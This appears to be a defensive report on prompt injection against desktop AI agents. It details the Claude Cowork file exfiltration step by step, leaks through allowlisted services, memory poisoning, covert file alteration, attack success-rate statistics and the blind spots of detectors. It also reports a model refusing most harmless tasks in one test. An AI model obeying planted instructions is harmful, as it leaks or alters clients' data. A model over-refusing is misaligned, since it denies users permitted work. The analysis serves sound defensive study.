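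Removing any one of the three prevents theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth sending. If it reads only what its user wrote, it never sees the attacker's instructions. If a hijacked agent cannot send data out, it may still collect a client's bank statements, but the attacker never receives them.

All three are broader than they look. Private data includes whatever the product remembers about its user. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got the ordinary Claude chat product to reveal a user's name, home city and employer from its memory of past conversations. Anthropic had limited which web addresses Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site where the links Claude chose to follow revealed the details. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

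Untrusted content can also come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step was to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. This was direct prompt injection, and the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. A solicitor who pastes in a prompt from a mailing list takes a similar risk.

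Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. His original article listed more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to leak data since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. He warned that vendors cannot do this for people who combine tools from different sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

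A hijacked agent can leak the contents of a file through tools that users might reasonably think only bring information in, such as web search. When an agent requests a web page, whoever runs the site receives the requested address, which can contain text copied from a private file. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make an agent in Notion, an office notes program, put a list of clients into a web search.

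OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. But The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that crafted content could get around these limits through a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web-page code. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

### The Claude Cowork leak of January 2026

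PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. It demonstrates all three conditions in an ordinary office task.

1. A user attaches a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploads a document found online that appears to be a skill for analysing property. It contains hidden instructions.
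3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the new skill. Claude opens the document, and the hidden text joins its context.
4. Following that text, Claude uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's own file-storage service. The planted text also supplies an access key, so the file goes to the attacker's Anthropic account and not to the user's.
5. The attacker opens the account, finds the file and can ask Claude questions about it.

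The stolen loan estimate contained financial figures and parts of people's social security numbers. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload.

Cowork had a barrier against this kind of theft. It ran Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the real one, and blocked that machine's connections to almost every outside site. But Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic, so the barrier let that traffic through. It checked that the file was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive it.

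PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better, sent out customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious technical guide. PromptArmor did not say how many attempts either attack took, so it is unclear how reliably the route works.

The user could have noticed the attack, because Cowork displayed a short line when it ran the command, and the user could expand that line to read the full request. But to recognise the theft, the user would have had to know that the access key belonged to someone else. Anthropic had advised people to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", and PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program.

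A leak may be even harder to detect afterwards. The original file is still in its folder, because the agent only copied it. Anthropic acknowledges that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The virtual machine also prevented the security software that many companies run on their computers from monitoring what Claude was doing inside it. In response, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

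### The earlier warning and the repair

Anthropic had known about the weakness since October 2025. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found it in Code Interpreter, the feature that lets Claude's chat product run code, and described it in *Claude Pirate* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Some news reports, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, place it in Claude Code instead. In his demonstration, a planted document made Claude save the user's latest conversation to a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. The default network setting allowed access only to a short list of sites that a user could easily have assumed were safe, including Anthropic's own service.

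His attack worked the first time. Claude then refused the planted text for a long time, until he found a version it accepted.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, saying it concerned the model's safety, not the product's security. He disagreed, writing that safety protects people from accidents and security protects them from adversaries. On 30 October Anthropic reversed its decision and blamed a process error, but the flaw could still be exploited when Cowork launched in January.

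After PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic said it would update Cowork's virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). In late May 2026, the company described the finished repair, which added a proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect outgoing traffic. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that session, so it rejects a key planted by an attacker. Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Seven months earlier, Rehberger had proposed much the same restriction, which would let Claude contact only the logged-in user's account.

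The repair closes the route that PromptArmor used. The evidence for it is mainly Anthropic's own account, which predates the July move to the cloud and describes Cowork running on the user's machine. The account therefore doesn't show how cloud sessions make the same check.

Researchers have since found other weaknesses in the local version. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that the security company Accomplish AI attached one folder to Cowork, sent a short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac. The agent escaped through a flaw in Linux, the operating system inside the virtual machine. The researchers typed the message themselves, so they tested the virtual machine and not the model's resistance to planted text. But the result suggests that a hijacked agent may be able to reach files outside the attached folder. Anthropic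 closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. Cowork later began running in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten their settings.

Anthropic also disputes a report by another security company, Armadin, of a way to remove Cowork's network restrictions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied that the attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. That is a fair reason to consider the flaw less serious than the January leak, which needed only a document.

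### When an approved service becomes a way out

Cowork's barrier relied on an allowlist, a list of the only sites a program may contact. Anthropic says it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of approving a site as permitting everything the site can do. The list included Anthropic's own service, which could accept files into any customer's account. A hijacked agent can send files to an attacker through an approved service if anyone can open an account there and the allowlist does not check which account receives the data.

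The point applies beyond Anthropic. Suppose a law firm lets its agent contact a popular file-sharing service to reach the firm's own folders. Unless access is also limited to the firm's account, the agent may be able to upload a client's file to a stranger's account on the same service, and the traffic will look like the firm's normal work.

Microsoft had a related problem a year earlier with EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack evaded both Microsoft's prompt injection filter and the feature that strips suspicious links from Copilot's answers. Copilot's answer then triggered an automatic request for an image through a Microsoft Teams address. The address was on Copilot's allowlist because it belonged to Microsoft, and a Microsoft service passed the data on to the attacker.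 The security group Aim Labs discovered the flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft patched it before the details became public, and follow-up analyses found no sign that criminals had used it.

Other companies have approved the wrong addresses too. Willison's posts include two cases from late 2025:

- Google's programming tool Antigravity allowed its browser, by default, to visit a public site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.
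- Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, still approved a web domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it themselves and received the details of sales contacts.

Willison points out in *The Summer of Johann* that approving a cloud-hosting company's entire domain is similarly dangerous, because an attacker can rent space there.

An agent can leak data even through an email to its own user. In May 2026, Willison described such a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without asking for approval. The email could contain images stored on an outside website. When the user opened the message, the images loaded, and the requests for them could carry data to the attacker, including OneDrive links that let anyone who had them download a file without signing in.

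Rehberger now argues that isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic are the real boundary around an agent, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The cases above support him, because closing the route stopped each leak whether or not the model could still be fooled. But they also show that a limit can work as designed and still let the file through.

### Attacks through the browser

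An attacker who controls an agent in a signed-in browser doesn't need a password. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. One targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

Claude's browser extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Claude's website. The security firm Manifold found that it didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, most recent Google document and calendar. The false request came from software rather than from text the agent read, so this isn't strictly prompt injection, but the agent still uses its owner's access for somebody else.

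According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack requires the victim to already have a rogue extension that can run scripts on Claude's website, and in the default mode Claude still asks for approval before acting. If the user has turned approval off, Claude reads the data silently. Anthropic had responded to an earlier version of the flaw in May by restricting other extensions to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says the change restricted the requests an extension could make but not who could make them. In early July, Manifold could still reproduce the attack on the current version.

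Malwarebytes also warns that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails or change documents in the user's name. An approval box offers some protection, but someone who uses Claude for email all day may not question an extra one.

### Changed figures and clauses

An attacker needs only planted text and an agent with write permission to alter a file. Blocking every route out of the computer doesn't prevent this, because the file never leaves. Anthropic accepts that a hijacked Claude could damage whatever is in the attached folder, and says it designed Cowork to confine the damage to that folder. That limit doesn't protect an accountant's client files if they are in the attached folder. Gal Moyal of the security firm Noma told Apostol that connected services are also at risk of "data removal or alteration".

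The best-documented alterations involve programming agents changing their own settings. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a case in which hidden text on a web page made Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, rewrite the file that controls which outside tools it uses. Kiro then launched a tool that the attacker controlled. Amazon fixed this in July. In Forever Security's tests, Codex also changed its own settings after reading a planted file. Attackers gain more from changing settings than from changing most client documents, because a changed setting can give them control of the computer. However, an agent that can rewrite a settings file can usually also rewrite client documents such as spreadsheets.

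A small change to a professional's files may do the most harm. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to enter forty invoices in a spreadsheet, and text in one of them makes the agent replace another supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The totals still add up, and the next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. Or suppose a solicitor asks an agent to tidy the formatting of a draft lease, and the hijacked agent also changes the notice period from six months to three. The new modification date raises no suspicion because the solicitor expects it. Comparing the draft with an earlier copy would reveal the change, but people rarely do that after a formatting job.

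An attacker who can't see the files has to write instructions without knowing exactly what the files contain, which makes precise alterations harder. This is less of an obstacle for the other party to a contract or lawsuit, who already has copies of many of the documents.

### Deleted records

Deleting files requires the same two things as altering them. When Codex accidentally deleted Mac users' home folders, the loss was hard to miss. An attacker could delete files more selectively, and a single file missing from a closed matter may go unnoticed until a client complains or an auditor asks for it.

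The agent's normal work can also hide a deletion. When someone asks an agent to sort a messy folder, they expect files to move and duplicates to disappear. If a therapist later can't find the notes of one session, the most likely explanations are that the agent filed them under the wrong name or that nobody wrote them up. Cloud storage can make the loss worse, because it normally deletes the file from every computer that shares the folder.

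Cowork lets users attach a folder so that Claude can write to it but not delete from it. This helps, but an agent that can write to a file may still be able to replace its contents, and the original information is lost if there is no older copy.

An attack can also stop someone from working without touching their files. PromptArmor found that after Claude tried to read a file whose contents didn't match its type, every later message in the conversation produced an error. The firm thought an attacker could probably trigger this through planted text, but didn't demonstrate it. The user would lose the conversation and would probably mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

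### Slanted summaries

An attacker can distort a summary just by getting the agent to read planted text. OpenAI warns in its description of Lockdown Mode that text planted in an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

For example, a financial adviser might ask an agent to compare six investment funds from their brochures. Hidden text in one brochure could lead the agent to play down that fund's exit charges. The adviser could then recommend the wrong fund even if every sentence in the comparison were true. The hidden message in the Connecticut court motion was an attempt at this kind of influence.

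A slanted summary may be the hardest of these harms to detect, because no file goes missing and there is no unexpected network traffic. The source documents are intact, so someone who read them in full would find the omission, but people use summaries to avoid doing that. Checking each statement against its source catches false statements but can miss what the agent left out. Even a reader who finds the error may blame the model's ordinary unreliability and never look for planted text in the brochure.

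### Planted text that stays in memory

Most of these attacks end with the session, but some persist because many agents keep notes about their users and reload them later. Another of the July attacks in Constantin's group poisoned an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a study by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stored hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and trusted it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

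The attack has three stages. The agent reads the planted text and saves a false memory about its user. In a later session, it retrieves that memory. The memory then influences an answer or an action. Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* (2026) summarises research that tested each stage separately. An attack can succeed at the first stage and fail at a later one, so a count of saved false memories would overstate the harm. The models affected included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used synthetic documents and sessions, so the results are better evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it would work in an office.

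Suppose planted text on a supplier's web page leads an agent to save a note that the practice has approved a new bank account for that supplier. A month later, the bookkeeper asks the agent to prepare the payments. The bookkeeper has never seen the web page, and every document in that day's session is genuine, so someone who checks those documents for planted text will find none.

According to Anthropic, planted text can persist in the product's official memory feature, in instruction files, in the attached folder and in the files that scheduled agents use to track their work. The agent reloads the text each time it starts, so closing a suspicious session doesn't necessarily end the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that an injection in Cowork could also set up a scheduled task to repeat the attack.

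Injected text that persists can also give an attacker continuing access after a single mistake. In January 2026, the security firm Radware described an attack on ChatGPT's connectors that could turn the assistant into what eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026) calls "a persistent spy inside users’ accounts". After a suspected attack, a practice therefore has to check the agent's saved memories, instruction files and scheduled tasks as well as the document that started it, because the agent may have copied the attacker's instructions there.

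## How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, meaning the share of attacks that achieve their aim in a test, range from 0% to 91%. The rate depends on the agent's task, how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can adapt, and which safeguards are on. Without these details, a percentage is of little use to someone deciding whether to give an agent a folder of client files.

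### One model, many rates

Anthropic reports its results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The table combines the July 2026 card for Opus 5 with the later card for Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic tested Opus 5 again. "Scanning" means only the part of auto mode that checks incoming material.

| Task | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
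|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Using a browser | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Controlling the screen | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, older attacker | None | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | None | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Scanning | 200 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

A scenario is a staged task in which the attacker tries to cause a particular harmful action. In the screen test, the 0.54% success rate represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario, so an office whose routine resembled it would face about 14 times the average risk.

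The coding results depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, used two versions of Shade, its automated attacker that improves with practice. It trained the older version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against newer ones. The stronger version trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. Both versions practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan then used for the test. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", which is fair, because a stranger who sends a solicitor a contract can't practise on that solicitor's files.

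The 91% may not be based entirely on Opus 5's answers either. In the later round of tests, a filter for dangerous hacking requests sometimes passed coding tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer. When Gray Swan repeated the test with the older attacker under these conditions, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid answers credited to Opus 5. The attack success rate was 2.68%, up from 0.56% in July, probably because Opus 4.8 gave so many of the answers.

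Scanning reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still got through at least once in every scenario. If one leaked file is a serious breach, a practice should care most about whether any attempt succeeds.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from nine companies. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email, 15 involved coding and eight involved controlling a screen. The final success rates cover 37 scenarios, because the researchers left out four from a trial round.

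In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. A lawyer might find this more worrying than an attack that steals a password, because nothing would prompt anyone to look for a problem.

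The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They could try an attack first and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, and they made 67,634 such submissions. The successes were 12.8% of those submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts as the denominator, which is reasonable, but another tester could report the higher figure from the same data.

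Success rates varied widely by model. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Still, they succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, resistance to attack correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

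Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents using tools, 3.13% against agents controlling a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. Most desktop work in a professional office resembles the first two settings. The order differed for some models. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when controlling a screen (1.1%) than when using tools (0.6%). Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it controlled a screen.

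The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. An attack that works against a strong model will therefore often work against weaker ones. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

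Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while most real attackers have to guess. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who sends a second email after seeing the reply to the first, as the other side in a negotiation easily could. The rates also come from 2025 models, most of them tested with their extra reasoning switched off.

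### LivePI and the local-document test

The competition used staged conversations. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested agents with real software. In May 2026 they reported running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat, web access, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. The attacker's goal in each case was one of five actions:

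- finding wallet details on the machine and emailing them out
- turning off the firewall and automatic security updates
- downloading and running a program
- sending a summary of the inbox to a stranger
- transferring cryptocurrency

The local-document test most closely resembles work in a professional's client folder. The researchers put planted text in an ordinary-looking to-do file and gave the agent a harmless job that involved inspecting files. They presented each of the five goals in ten ways, for a total of 50 cases.

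| Model | Local documents (50 cases) | Email (50 cases) | All 169 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 6% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 12% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 34% | 20% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 6% | 27.8% |

Attacks through a file on the computer succeeded more often than attacks through an email for four of the five models. An office that guards its inbox but trusts its own folders may therefore be overlooking the greater risk, at least with these models and this agent. Success rates also varied widely by model. The same file attack worked in half the cases against GLM-5 and in none against Opus 4.6.

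Opus 4.6 had no failures in 50 cases, but its true failure rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 6%, by the same rule of thumb as for the browser test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

The totals in the last column depend heavily on the mix of cases. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model, at least partly because OpenClaw labelled messages from other members of the group as if the user had written them. Those attacks account for 15 of Opus 4.6's 18 failures. In the other 154 cases, attacks succeeded against it 1.9% of the time. A practice could choose the most resistant model and still be exposed by the software around it.

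LivePI tests attacks aimed at theft or destruction. It doesn't test attacks that change a figure in a spreadsheet or slant a summary, so an agent with a perfect score could still be vulnerable to those. Its test documents were also plain text files, and OpenClaw lacks the safeguards that a vendor such as Anthropic builds into its own product. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about agents that people assemble themselves than as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed against Claude Cowork or ChatGPT Work.

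### Anthropic's figures through 2026

In its early 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that attacks on screen-controlling agents without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. VentureBeat summarised the card as showing that persistent attackers get through the defences more than half the time.

In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 81 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded, or 0.08%. The 17.8% and 31.5% rates come from different tasks and attacks, so the higher rate for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that Claude became easier to fool. However, the blog cozypet reports that Anthropic's own card described Opus 4.8 as less resistant to injection than Opus 4.7 when neither had safeguards.

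Opus 5 followed in July and reduced the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards to 3.70%. In the same test, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, which was among the easiest models to attack. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. A vendor who advertises only one of those results would be accurate but could mislead a buyer.

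The perfect browser score with auto mode comes from a test that reused older attacks. In the later card, Anthropic explains that its testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models. This tests whether attacks that beat an older model still work, which is easier to pass than a test in which skilled attackers study the new model with its safeguards on and try to get past both.

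Anthropic's cards also include a test, built by Gray Swan from its public competitions, that measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or 15 attempts. In July, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Gray Swan then enlarged the test from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's figures rose to 0.4% and 4.8% on the new edition. The rise reflects the new material, and perhaps the practice of passing some requests to an older model, so the risk to Opus 5 users didn't suddenly increase.

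Attacks in the new edition succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 5. The success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks were on agents controlling a screen, where the chance of success within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.0% for agents using tools. For a practice that lets an agent control the desktop, the 4.1% figure is therefore more relevant than the 1.0% average.

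Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. But the card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists text pasted into a user's message among the things the model handles differently. The two may be connected, so the better test scores may not apply when an accountant pastes a stranger's email into a request.

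Cheaper models matter too, because offices may use them for bulk work and PromptArmor's Cowork demonstration ran on one. Pogorelec (October 2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

Anthropic upgraded its top models again on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new models' system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz lists among the parts he reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone choosing a model now should start with that section, since the Fable 5.1 figures describe the previous version.

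### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Google

Gray Swan's test is the closest thing to a common measure. In the July edition, an attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That was ten times the rate for Opus 5. The rates for the less capable GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. In the later edition, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate in that group, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

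These comparisons come from Anthropic, which competes with the other companies and helped to build the test. Some details of the method make Anthropic's lead more believable. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but tested the rival models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Anthropic also excluded models that people had attacked in the competitions from the later comparison, because Gray Swan's attacks tend to work better on them. In July it had included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that the result wasn't directly comparable.

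But this test ranks models rather than the products a professional would buy. ChatGPT Work and Google's office tools have their own permissions and filters, which a test of the model alone may leave out. Each company that took part in the original competition also received the attacks on its own models and could learn from them. The rankings date from mid-2026 and may not hold for the companies' newest models.

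OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 Mini come from short tests of whether the model keeps to a rule. Its 11.7% is therefore not comparable with Fable 5.1's 1.0%, and the two figures don't show that one model is 12 times safer than the other.

### From one document to a year's work

A professional needs to know the risk over months of use, and a small risk per document can add up. Let p be the chance that a document contains an attack and that the attack succeeds. The chance that the document causes no harm is 1 − p. If the documents are independent, meaning that the outcome for one doesn't affect the odds for the next, the chance that n documents all cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore:

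1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that opens 40 documents a day will open 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. If each document has a 0.01% (one in 10,000) chance of leading to a successful attack, the chance of at least one successful attack in that year is about 63%.

This p combines the chance that a document is hostile with the chance that a hostile document succeeds, and the tests measure only the second. For Opus 5, a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts implies about 0.13% per attempt, because 1 − (1 − 0.0013)^15 is about 0.02. For p to reach 0.01% at that rate, roughly one in every 13 documents would have to be hostile. Very few offices would receive that many. If 10 of the year's 10,000 documents were hostile, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 1.3%. If 50 were, it would be about 6.5%.

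The number of hostile documents a practice receives therefore matters as much as the model's resistance to them, and that number will vary. A solicitor in a bitter lawsuit may have one determined opponent who sends hundreds of documents, while a bookkeeper with 20 long-standing clients may never receive a hostile one.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results from Gray Swan's test. The last column shows the result if the office receives 50 hostile documents of the same quality as the attacks in the test.

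| Model and edition of the test | Measured within 15 attempts | Implied per attempt | Measured on one attempt | Calculated for 50 hostile documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, later | 1.0% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Opus 5, July | 2.0% | 0.13% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, later | 4.8% | 0.33% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Fable 5, later | 6.5% | 0.45% | 0.6% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 20.0% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 52% |

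A change in the test more than doubled the figure for Opus 5 from one row to the other, which is a reason not to take the last column too literally.

### Why real attempts are not independent

In every row of that table, the measured success rate for one attempt is higher than the single-attempt rate implied by the result for 15 attempts. Rounding may explain the gap for the smallest figures, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the measured rate is twice the implied one. The gap probably arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others, as in the screen test, where every success came in one scenario.

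Suppose, as an extreme case, that every attack beats the setup at one office in ten and no attack beats the setups at the other nine. A single attack on an office chosen at random has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of fifty attacks on that office succeeds is also 10%, because if the first fails, the rest will too. The formula for independent attempts would give 99.5%.

In real tests, more attempts raised the attacker's success rate, but by less than if each attempt had been independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap is larger in the screen results for Opus 4.6. Starting from 17.8% for one attempt, independent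 attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, but the real attacker needed up to 200.

Extending a result from 15 attempts to 50 therefore tends to overstate the risk, so 6.5% is probably too high for 50 similar attacks on one office. The tests also tend to overstate the risk for other reasons. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked against several models, and most hostile documents will be cruder. A real attacker usually can't see the user's setup, and each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice.

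The risk is higher if an attacker learns from earlier attempts, because later ones are then more likely to succeed. The opposing party in a negotiation, for example, might see replies that the agent drafted and work out what it had read and obeyed. In the competition, the total number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants as a group didn't run out of ideas. Against some models, successes came faster partway through, possibly because participants reused an approach that one of them had found. Planted text that stays in an agent's memory also raises the risk, since one success can affect many later tasks.

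Attacks on different offices aren't independent either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If many practices use the same model with the same settings, an email that fools one agent is likely to fool many of the others on the same day. A practice with a 1% risk in a given year may therefore be breached in the same year as its competitors, and the vendor's fix may arrive only after the first files have been taken.

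## Defences built into the agent

The makers of desktop agents rely on four main defences. They train the model to ignore planted text, run detectors over what it reads and does, confine it in a sandbox, and ask the user to approve risky steps. Training and detectors depend on a model judging text correctly, so they fail some of the time. A sandbox is more predictable, but it enforces only the limits someone has set. Researchers have also designed agents in which planted text cannot add steps to a task, but these agents complete fewer tasks.

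### Training against planted text

Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection using reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. In training, Claude reads simulated web pages containing planted instructions, some written to sound urgent or official, and is rewarded for recognising and refusing them. Like OpenAI's training, this makes the right tool call more likely, but it adds no separate check when the model opens a client's document.

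This defence doesn't interrupt the user, but it can make a model too suspicious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, office chat and travel. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment, which was designed for studying prompt injection, with attacks. The refusal rate in a real office could therefore be much lower.

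Training is weakest against requests that look ordinary. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran ten difficult attacks against Claude with its default safeguards on. Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Sonnet 5 failed to resist two. Both were emails from an address that resembled a colleague's, and Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to the impostor. Only the address was wrong, and a busy person could have made the same mistake.

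### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often itself a model, that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two detectors that auto mode uses. One scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If a passage looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the detector leaves it in place and adds a warning to distrust the passage and return to the user's request.

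The other detector checks actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. A planted instruction therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to get a call allowed. The detector compares each call with more than 20 rules against actions such as mass deletion, and then with what the user authorised. If it blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

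The action detector runs a quick check that flags anything doubtful, then a slower one that reviews what was flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But they missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

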